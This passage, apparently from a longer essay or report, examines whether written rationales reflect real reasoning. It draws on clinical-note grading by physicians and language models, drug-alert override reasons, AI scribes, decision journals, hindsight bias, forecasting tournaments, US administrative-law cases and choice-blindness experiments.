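Three physicians who scored the same 50 notes agreed closely, with a score of 0.84 where 1 is perfect. But they had only the notes and not the patients' full charts, so they judged whether a doctor had shown reasoning, not whether it was accurate. The note in the table would still get ten points if the breathless woman's X-ray had really shown pneumonia. It would also get ten if a colleague had told the doctor on the phone that she had heart failure, and he had decided before seeing the X-ray. The tool measures something close to completeness, so a high score doesn't show that the reasons are sound or faithful.

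### Language models as graders

Supervisors seldom have time to grade notes, so the same group tried to automate the grading. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025) used admission notes written by residents at New York University and the University of Cincinnati. The group developed its models on 1,150 notes from 2020 and 2021 and tested the best ones on 247 notes from the second half of 2023. It judged the models against physicians' scores.

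The researchers first had to simplify the rubric. They left out the interpretive summary because it was too complex for their technology. They merged the two explanation domains because early experiments suggested that models would struggle to distinguish explanations of the lead diagnosis from explanations of alternatives. This left two scores, each from 0 to 2, for the differential diagnosis and the explanation. Human raters agreed well on both, at 0.83 and 0.77 in New York and 0.83 and 0.84 in Cincinnati, although the Cincinnati figures come from only 20 notes.

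In New York the best model was NYUTron, a small language model that the university had trained on its own clinical notes. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a note that deserved a given score above one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the new notes NYUTron reached 0.87 at spotting a missing differential diagnosis and 0.89 at spotting a full one. In development it had been close to guessing (0.57) on the middle score, so the researchers gave that score to any note that neither of the other two models had flagged. For explanations, the only usable model separated notes with full marks from all the others. It reached 0.85 in New York, while a different language model reached 0.75 in Cincinnati.

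These figures measure something different from the agreement between physicians, so they do not show how close the models came to replacing a second human rater. The models also did not explain their scores. The researchers intend the models for feedback to residents, not for decisions about anyone's career. They note that newer generative models, which they could not use on patient data when they began, might be able to explain their scores.

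In Cincinnati the best grader of differential diagnoses was an older kind of program, which did better than a language model making an overall judgement. The program picks out diagnoses and ranking phrases such as "most likely", and gives full marks for two different diagnoses and a ranking phrase. This simple rule came fairly close to the physicians' scores, which suggests that those scores depend largely on visible features of the text that a resident could supply without any extra thought. Both hospitals plan to show residents their percentage of high-quality notes on a dashboard, with targets. Some residents will probably think harder about alternatives as a result, and others will learn to add "less likely pneumonia", but the program would score both kinds of note the same.

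### Reasons that software demands

A doctor can choose how much to explain when writing an assessment, but has less choice when prescribing. If he orders a drug that may react badly with one the patient already takes, the prescribing software shows a warning, and many systems will not let him override it until he gives a reason. Hospitals have collected millions of these reasons, which can be used to study what people write when they are required to explain a decision.

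In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked such reasons against what clinicians did next. Their data came from 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software offered four ready-made reasons, plus "other" with a box for an explanation. The researchers randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often. These clinicians included doctors, nurses and medical assistants. The researchers judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate and checked the patients' charts to see what had happened. The results for the four most common choices follow.

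| Reason chosen | Overrides | What the charts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | Monitoring done in 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | Dose adjusted, or monitored where the warning named no dose, in 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time on the newer drug in 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | A potential reason in 70 (87.5%) |

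In the first row, clinicians who said they would monitor a patient did so only about a third of the time. This is a safety problem, but it is weaker evidence that the clinicians were dishonest. A doctor may intend to order a blood test and then forget, or the patient may have had the test at a clinic whose records the researchers could not see. The researchers also set a deadline for each test, three days for one drug and twelve weeks for another, and counted a late test as a failure to monitor. Some clinicians probably did click "will monitor" just to get past the warning, and Slight and colleagues suspect that some chose reasons at random, but the charts don't show which clinicians did this and which forgot.

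A doctor who writes "will monitor" and orders the test on time may still have prescribed the drug because the patient asked for it. "Will monitor" is a plan for dealing with the risk, and doesn't explain why the drug was worth the risk. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 override studies, found that it was one of the two most common reasons for overriding an alert, along with the patient having tolerated the drug before. Both are typical menu options, so their popularity may reflect what the software's designers offered as much as what clinicians were thinking.

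The bottom row of the table suggests the opposite. When clinicians chose "other" and left the box empty, the charts still contained a potential reason for seven out of eight of them. In 47 of the 80 cases, the patient had been on both drugs before. An empty box is therefore poor evidence that a clinician had no reason. But the reviewers, like the readers of the table about bicycle lamps, could not know whether the clinician had been thinking of the earlier prescriptions.

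People write even less when warnings are constant. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined every drug warning at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 4.23 million of them, or 95%. They chose the menu option for giving no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which also gives no reason. They typed in the free-text box for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters, such as "S", "CCCC" and "Gjgfh".

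Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and found 79% of them appropriate. That sample took similar numbers from most types of warning, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for all 4.23 million, but many of the doctors evidently had good grounds for decisions that they recorded as "CCCC". The doctors also had little reason to take the warnings seriously. For patients staying in the hospital, the software issued more than three warnings for each drug ordered, and four-fifths of all its warnings were about duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several of these and would have little to explain in response.

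Clinicians wrote more useful comments when a warning concerned a real decision. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a warning that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases and had to choose a reason each time. They also added 98 comments. One comment was just "x", but others gave specific reasons that a colleague could check, such as a past dangerous reaction to the drug or excellent readings at home.

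Several comments were complaints about timing. The warning appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, often before the visit had started, and one doctor pointed out that he or she had never met the patient. The software prompted doctors to explain a decision they had not yet made. They could also skip the explanation by clicking "remind me next visit", which they did 14.6% of the time. Samal and colleagues think some were short of time and others may have been avoiding the question.

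Hospitals sometimes ask for reasons in order to change decisions rather than to keep a record, as in a well-known trial that made doctors justify their antibiotic prescriptions. For someone who wants a record, these studies suggest asking rarely, after the decision, and about cases where the answer is not obvious. They also suggest always including a "no particular reason" option in a menu, because people who have no reason will otherwise pick one from the list.

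### Notes that AI helps to write

When a clinician leaves a box empty or fills it with "CCCC", the reason is obviously missing. AI systems can now fill such gaps with fluent medical prose. The strongest evidence about how this affects notes comes from a randomized trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The researchers assigned 52 officers to work with an AI system and 51 to work without it, and analysed 9,347 patient visits.

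The system used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. It read what the officer typed during the visit and returned advice on diagnosis and treatment, with a green, yellow or red signal showing how serious any problems it found were. Officers could ignore the advice, follow it, or copy parts of it into the note.

Experts then graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with the AI did better on everything the experts looked at. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 for the completeness of the note and 1.71 for the treatment plan. Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the others, and the gap was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving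 of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Agweyu and colleagues treat the higher ratings as a sign that the officers' diagnostic reasoning improved. That may be right, since advice from a capable model could well remind an officer of a disease they had forgotten. But the officers may also have reasoned as before and written more of it down because the AI pointed out gaps, or pasted in the AI's reasoning. The grades measure the officer and the model together. In 1,000 visits with a red signal, the officers followed the AI's advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they did not simply obey it.

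*AI scribes*, a more common kind of assistance, listen to a visit and draft the note. Evidence on the quality of their notes is mixed. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments and gave the scribe's notes 37.1 points out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians'. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. In contrast, UW Medicine (2026) reported that a study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former American soldiers, found scribes' notes worse than human ones, especially for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. According to NEJM Clinician, that study tested 11 scribes on recordings of five simulated visits, some with background noise, masks or accents. The people writing the comparison notes also worked from the recordings,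 so they may have been more careful than a busy doctor would be.

AI scribes seem to be weakest at recording doctors' reasoning. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (2026) analysed online discussions in which clinicians broadly agreed that scribes handle the patient's history well but that their assessments and plans are often "borderline useless". This is not very surprising, because a scribe has no access to reasoning that the doctor doesn't say aloud. A doctor who is wondering about cancer, for example, may not mention it in front of the patient until he has a test result, so the scribe can only leave the reason out or supply a plausible one.

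Clinicians are supposed to correct the draft before they sign it, and some change much more than others. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) had editing data on 960 notes. Clinicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 2% to 69%. They signed 15% of the notes without changing anything. A doctor who changes nothing may have checked every line and agreed with it, or may have signed the note without reading it.

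### Why a better note can be weaker evidence

A reason in a note is evidence of what the doctor thought only if doctors who did not have that thought are less likely to write it. To see how AI changes this, suppose 200 doctors each see a breathless patient, and half of them consider a blood clot in the lung. Without AI, 60 of the 100 who considered a clot mention it in their notes, as do 5 of the other 100, who copied it from an earlier note. If a note mentions a clot, there is then a 60/65, or 92%, chance that the doctor considered it.

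Suppose all of these doctors now have an AI that drafts their notes and suggests a clot whenever a patient is breathless. Then 95 of the doctors who thought of a clot mention it, and so do 80 who didn't think of it but accepted the draft. Far more of the notes now cover a dangerous possibility, and they would rightly score higher on a rubric. But a reader who sees a clot mentioned can be only 54% sure (95/175) that the doctor thought of it, barely more than the 50% the reader would have assumed without reading the note.

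The second set of notes may well be better for patients, because the next doctor to read the chart will be reminded of the clot no matter who thought of it. But those notes are less useful to people who want to know how the doctor reasoned, such as a supervisor assessing a trainee or a developer collecting examples of expert judgement. A developer who collected the Kenyan officers' notes for that purpose would partly be collecting GPT-4o's judgement.

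The timing of the AI's text also matters. If the doctor reads a suggestion before deciding and it persuades him, the AI's reason produced the decision, and a note that states it is faithful even though the idea was not his own. Bad advice can also persuade doctors. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct first judgement in about 5% of prescribing cases after receiving wrong automated advice. A scribe's draft usually arrives after the visit, when the doctor has often already chosen the treatment. Any reason the scribe adds after that choice is a post-hoc rationalization that the doctor only has to accept.

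Writing the note can also be part of the thinking. *AI Scribes* (2026) points out that clinicians weigh what matters and test their ideas as they write, and asks what happens to this thinking when a machine writes the note. A doctor who starts to type why the patient does not have a clot may realise that he has not ruled it out. If he only approves a machine's paragraph, he may never notice, and there will be less reasoning to record.

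*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study at Yale, had 47 volunteer first-year medical students write their own note on a simulated patient before they saw an AI scribe's version. The students then revised their notes with the AI's in front of them. Their scores for the assessment section of the note hardly changed (79.3 out of 100 before and 78.7 after). The students were beginners who already wrote good notes, and busy doctors would be unlikely to write everything twice.

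Doctors might agree to write two sentences. Before the software shows him its draft of the note, a doctor could type his main diagnosis, the strongest alternative and his reason for preferring the first. The hospital could store those sentences with the time he wrote them, along with the draft and his edits. If he deletes "pneumonia" and writes "clot, because her calf is swollen", the change is good evidence that he had his own view, although he might make other changes to satisfy an insurer. Most hospitals would then have two versions of the reasoning in the same record, a short one the doctor wrote and a longer, more polished one that the software drafted and he signed.

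## Decision journals and other reasons dated before the outcome

The doctor's two sentences would be useful mainly because of when he typed them. Some people apply the same idea to their own decisions by keeping a *decision journal*, where they write down an important decision and their reasons before they know how it will turn out, then return to the entry months later. If the credit officer had kept one, her entry for the bakery might look like this.

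| Field | What the officer writes |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 October, 10:20, before sending the approval |
| Situation | Bakery wants $40,000 for an oven. Credit score is 588, so the software rejected it |
| Options | Lend $40,000; lend $25,000 (won't pay for the oven); ask for a guarantor (too slow); refuse |
| Reasons | A flood caused the four missed payments, and sales are back to their old level |
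| Expected result | 80% chance that the bakery makes every payment for 12 months |
| What would change my mind | The hotel that buys a third of the bread says it will not renew in the spring |
| State of mind | Tired, third file of the morning |
| Review date | 14 October next year |

Most of these fields appear in Farnam Street's *Decision Journal*, a template from a popular website about decision-making. A printed version (Farnam Street, 2022) has boxes to tick for moods such as "tired" and "angry", and sets the review for six months after the decision. Neither version has a field for what would change the writer's mind, though another template, also called *Decision Journal*, does. That field is useful because it commits the officer in advance to treating the loss of the hotel as bad news.

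The management writer Peter Drucker recommended a simpler version. In *Managing Oneself* (Harvard Business Review, 1999), he advised readers to write down what they expected from each key decision and compare it with the result nine or 12 months later. He thought this was the only way to discover one's strengths. In a passage quoted in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, he traced the practice to Jesuit priests and Calvinist pastors and said he had followed it for 50 years.

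Investors have a different argument for decision journals. In the Farnam Street interview *Michael Mauboussin*, the investment strategist recalls asking the psychologist Daniel Kahneman what single thing would most improve an investor's results. Kahneman told him to buy a cheap notebook and keep track of his decisions. Mauboussin explains that people otherwise adjust their memory of a decision in their own favour. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* quotes Kahneman directly in much the same words, so it is hard to tell how much of the wording is Kahneman's rather than Mauboussin's recollection.

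### Remembering a forecast after the event

Mauboussin was describing *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints a 1975 paper in which people read about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told an outcome thought it more likely than those who had not. They also changed their minds about which facts in the passage were relevant, which matters more for recording reasons. An officer who hears that the bakery has defaulted may remember being less confident than she was and worrying about the hotel more than she did.

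In a second experiment, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates and reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which results they believed had happened.

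For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students gave numbers that were too high more often than too low. If their mistakes had been random, about half would have done so. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% of students erred in the expected direction, which could easily be chance.

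These percentages don't show how far the students' memories had moved. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. By those lines, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would later remember giving it about 61% if it had happened, and about 20% if it had not. The 61% is a rough estimate, because few of the events that students thought unlikely took place.

The researchers also asked students who had made no forecasts what they would have predicted before the trip. These students leaned towards the known results about as often as those who had made forecasts, so writing down a number seems to have done little to help students remember it. A journal would therefore correct the officer's memory only if she reread it.

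Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one repeat with 890 people that found the bias again and two that did not, one of them in 2025. None of the three repeated the study of Nixon's trips.

Even if hindsight bias is as strong as the Nixon study suggests, keeping a journal might not lead the officer to make better loans. People who recommend journals offer very little evidence that it would. Farnam Street and Mauboussin cite no trial comparing people who kept a journal with people who didn't, and Drucker appealed to his own experience. None of them offers direct evidence that people record their reasons more accurately in a journal. A bank could test whether journals improve lending by asking a random half of its officers to keep one and comparing the default rates on the two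 groups' loans a few years later.

### Scoring the entries

An officer who writes probabilities in her journal can at least find out how good her forecasts are. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For each entry, she takes the difference between her probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. Her score is the average of these squares, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

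Suppose she has written "80% chance of repaying" for ten loans, and six borrowers repay. Each of those six adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the four defaults adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.8, which divided by ten loans gives a score of 0.28. If she had written 60% each time, the two figures would have been 0.16 and 0.36, and her score would have been 0.24. Even 50% for every loan, which always scores 0.25, would have been better than 80%.

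Ten entries are too few for her to conclude that she is overconfident. If every borrower had an 80% chance of repaying, independently of the others, six or fewer out of ten would still repay about one time in eight. She would need many more entries, and most people do not make important decisions that often.

The officer also gets the best Brier score on average by writing the probability she actually believes, but no comparable formula rewards her for writing the reason she actually acted on. A colleague who also gave the bakery 80%, but only because he liked the owner, would get the same score. The bakery might also repay for a reason that neither of them thought of. Mauboussin mentions an investor whose stock goes up for very different reasons from the ones he expected. The investor can find this out only by checking what he wrote.

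The officer could also make a separate forecast to test her reason. If sales have recovered, the bakery should take in about as much this winter as in the winter before the flood, and she could write down how likely she thinks that is. A bad winter would suggest that her reason was unsound, though a good one still wouldn't show that the sales figures were what persuaded her.

### Reasons in forecasting tournaments

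Researchers have studied written reasons much more closely in forecasting tournaments, where thousands of people predict world events and often explain their predictions. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) uses two datasets from tournaments run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. One contains 27,507 forecasts that 485 people made in 2019, and the other 69,263 forecasts from an earlier tournament that ended in 2015. The researchers kept only each person's first rationale on each question.

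One forecasting question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The second forecaster was using a *comparison class*, a set of similar cases that shows how often such things happen. Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to detect comparison classes from the wording of a rationale, and used another to measure how far the writer had weighed conflicting views.

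Forecasters who scored higher on either measure tended to be more accurate. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation with accuracy for comparison classes was 0.18 in the 2019 data and 0.32 in the earlier data. For conflicting views, it was 0.20 in the 2019 data and 0.28 in the earlier data. The largest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in accuracy between forecasters.

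These results suggest that a written rationale contains some information about the quality of the judgement, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from experts' reasons. They do not show that writing a rationale made anyone more accurate, or that the forecasters had reasoned as they wrote. Many forecasters in the earlier tournament had also taken a course that taught them to use comparison classes, so some may have mentioned one for that reason.

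In the last year of that tournament, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers agreed only loosely with what the program found in their rationales (a correlation of 0.29), and were about half as good as the program's findings at predicting accuracy (0.15 compared with 0.33). Some of the disagreement came from the program's errors, since its correlation with human readers was only 0.52. Even so, a developer who can collect either a tick-box answer or a few sentences of explanation should probably collect the sentences.

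A longer explanation isn't necessarily a better one. Forecasters who knew the organisers would grade their rationales wrote about 21 more words each time but were only slightly more accurate. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that human ratings of rationales tracked accuracy less consistently than the researchers' own measures of the text, and that raters gave too much weight to length. The researchers' measures were better at spotting weak forecasters than at picking out the very best. A forecaster's past accuracy was still a better guide than her explanations.

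Tournament rationales may also differ from an expert's reasons for a decision at work. In the 2019 data, they averaged 73 words. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the format keeps rationales short, because organisers need at least 30 questions to identify the best forecasters and nobody can spend ten hours on each. Tournament forecasters also have little to gain from a wrong forecast, whereas a loan officer may have a sales target to meet.

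Developers of AI forecasters also want to know why some forecasters do better than others. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy rankings give little insight into this. They tested agents on 1,417 questions about past events, using a fixed library of 15 million documents, and kept the agents' full written reasoning. An agent can forecast a past event without hindsight if neither the library nor its training reveals the result. Researchers can therefore give it the same decision again under the same conditions, which is impossible with an officer who knows that the bakery defaulted.

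### The reasons an agency gave at the time

American courts have a rule against reasons given after a decision, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved a plan that gave the managers only what they had paid for those shares plus 4% interest, while other shareholders received stock in the new company. The SEC said it was applying principles the courts had already established.

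The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's long experience with reorganisations justified the order. That might have been a good reason, but the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that ground.

The Court is more lenient with judges. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeals court normally lets the result stand, because sending the case back would waste time. But Congress had given the SEC the job of deciding what was fair to investors, so the Court could not decide that for the SEC.

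The SEC then reconsidered the case, wrote a new rationale and reached the same result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947), so the managers lost their shares despite having won four years earlier. The rule had made the SEC record a better reason, but it could not show whether the SEC had decided for that reason or had looked for it to defend a decision already made.

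The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that let some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work there temporarily. The acting head of the department ended it in September 2017, giving as her only reason that it was unlawful. Nine months later her successor defended the decision with further reasons, including a preference for leaving such matters to Congress.

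The Court refused to consider the new reasons. It said the department could explain its original reason more fully, or make a new decision and give new reasons for it. The government objected that a new decision would be an empty formality. The Court answered that people can have more confidence in reasons officials give when they act, since later reasons may simply be convenient in litigation. The Court's objection was to the timing of the new reasons, so it did not matter that they came from the head of the department instead of a lawyer.

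The department could have withdrawn work permits and other benefits while still putting off deportations, but the original memo never discussed this option. The Court held that this omission alone made the decision unlawful. The architects who seldom wrote down the alternatives they had rejected would have had the same trouble defending their designs.

### What a date secures

A date can rule out hindsight only if any later change to the entry leaves a trace. The officer could add a line about the hotel to a paper notebook after the bakery defaults, and an engineer could change a DRed chart that kept no log of edits. Some journals can be filled in before or after a decision, including a template from Precision Nutrition (2021), a company that trains nutrition coaches. Writing at either time may help a coach reflect, but an entry she writes after seeing the result is open to the same distortions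 as the students' memories of their forecasts.

Suppose the bank's system locks the officer's entry at 10:20 on 14 October, a year before the bank learns whether the bakery repaid. The outcome can't have influenced the entry. But if she made up her mind at 10:05, when she saw the owner's name, and spent the next 15 minutes looking for reasons, the entry is still a post-hoc rationalization.

Writing the entry before the choice does not solve the problem if someone writes it for show. In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce announced that the next census would ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found this rationale reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. According to Justia's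 *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary had started trying to add the question a week after taking office, with no concern for the Act. Before turning to the Voting Rights Act, his staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data.

The Secretary had given his reason at the proper time, and it would have justified the decision, but the Court rejected it because separate evidence showed what he and his staff had been doing beforehand. A company that reads its employees' journals will seldom have such evidence, and some employees will write with the company in mind. An earlier Farnam Street article, which the website Trading Game reposted, mentions people who "doctor decision journals for optics over substance".

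An officer who keeps a private journal has less reason to do that. She could still be sincerely wrong about why she approved the loan, and would then write the same mistaken reason at 10:05, at 10:20 or a year later.

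## Whether experts can say what moved them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed dozens of experiments in which people were sincerely mistaken about why they made a judgement, and added several of their own. They concluded that people often cannot observe what influenced a judgement, so they work out a plausible cause without noticing that they are doing so. An expert who honestly wants to record her reasons could therefore record the wrong ones.

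### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone said no when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered.

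*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosopher's reply, objects that the experiment tests whether people know the causes of their thinking, when introspection can only be expected to reveal the thinking itself. On this view, a shopper may report correctly that she compared the stockings and that the last pair seemed softest, without knowing that its position made it seem so. This is a fair defence of the shopper, but it doesn't help someone who collects rationales to predict decisions, because they couldn't tell from anything she said that moving the stockings would change her choice.

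Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their experiments therefore don't show how often people are wrong in general.

Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, suggests where such answers come from. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five details, so that only some readers learned, for example, that the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They compared the ratings to measure how much each detail affected them. They then asked the readers how much each detail had influenced their ratings, and asked other people who had never seen the file to guess.

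Readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence (a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects), but not about what had affected how much they liked her (−0.31). People who had never seen the file were about as accurate on both. Most people know that good grades make a person seem clever, so the readers could have been right about intelligence without any insight into their own minds. However, the researchers compared group averages, so some individual readers may have known how they differed from the rest.

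Under Nisbett and Wilson's strict test, an account shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a stranger's guess. Suppose the credit officer says, correctly, that she worries about applicants who have missed payments. Anyone who had read the bank's lending manual would have guessed this, so a developer could have learned it from the manual instead.

### Defending a choice one never made

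The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the group, but it can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about her own reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

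People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once. Even those with unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. Adding everyone who said afterwards that they had spotted something brought the total to at most 26% of all swaps. Some people justified their choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, while others praised a feature that only their original choice had, such as a smile. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found the ones that did just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

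The researchers named this effect *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists had often cited but seldom built on. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the effect as widely replicated, including for consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions. According to *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, more than 70% of participants typically miss the swap. It also describes experiments in which people watched a film of a mock crime and later had to justify identifying a face they had not picked.

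None of this shows how often professionals do the same in their own field, where they know more and the choice matters more. If the credit officer got the bakery's file back that afternoon marked "rejected", she would probably notice, but a year later she might not.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may be less blind to swapped choices than they seem. In each of 30 trials, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer. In eight of the trials, the computer then showed them the one they hadn't chosen. They reported 56% of these swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs again, they identified 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened more at the wrong photographs, even when they didn't report the swap.

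Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment but later identified an average of nearly seven of the eight swaps. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had still given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain some of the gap. People are more likely to suspect a computer error than to doubt a photograph someone has just handed them, and eight swaps are easier to notice than three. Someone who remembers which photograph she preferred could also identify a swap afterwards even if she missed it at the time. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment ruled out that people were simply afraid to speak up. The true rate of choice blindness is therefore uncertain and probably depends a lot on the set-up.

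The new findings don't make collected rationales much more trustworthy. People may sincerely explain choices they never made, as Johansson and colleagues argue, or many may knowingly supply reasons for such a choice because the situation seems to call for them, as Grassi and colleagues argue. Some of the clinicians who clicked "will monitor" to get past a drug warning may have been doing the latter.

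### What people can report

Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a good deal about what passes through their minds. They describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. When Maier asked how they got the idea, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. One participant, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

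The professor may have pictured monkeys, but could not observe how a moving cord had led to that picture. The main reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), depends on the same distinction. Ericsson and Simon argue that people can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is in *working memory* (they call it short-term memory), which holds only a few items at a time. People go wrong when asked about something they never attended to, such as the position of a stocking, because they have to infer the answer.

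For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can say "seven times 45", "carry three" and "315" as she goes, because she briefly holds each in mind. If she adds three and four, the answer comes straight from long-term memory, so she has no intermediate step to report.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report by how much extra work the speaker has to do. The examples here come from an officer reading the bakery's file.

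| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Expected effect on her thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words that are already in her mind | "March, eighteen thousand" | None |
| 2 | Puts an image or another wordless thought into words | "It dips, then it comes back up" | May slow her down slightly |
| 3 | Selects, interprets or explains her thoughts | "I'm relying on sales because they show she can repay" | May change what she thinks about |

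In the *think-aloud* method, a researcher asks for the first two levels only. The person says whatever she is thinking while she works, and if she falls silent, the researcher reminds her to keep talking. The practical rule is to ask "what are you thinking?" during the work, not "why did you do that?" later. Asking right after a short task can also work, because some of the thoughts are still in working memory. A loan officer questioned after a morning of similar files is likely to confuse one with another, or to describe how a loan should be assessed rather than how she assessed it.

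The wording of a question also matters. If a researcher asks, "Did you consider the hotel contract?", the officer can say yes without remembering anything. Ericsson and Simon would give more weight to her answer if she brought up the contract herself.

Thinking aloud can still miss influences that the expert doesn't notice, as with the stockings. An officer who likes the bakery's owner may read out sales figures for ten minutes and never mention him, because she is not thinking about him. The transcript also wouldn't show how much weight she gave to what she did mention. A transcript is good material for a rationale record, but someone still has to work out the reasons from it.

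### Talking and explaining

If thinking aloud changed how people work, a transcript would describe a different decision from the one they would have made in silence. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud made no detectable difference to how well people performed (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to slow them down. But people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than people who worked in silence.

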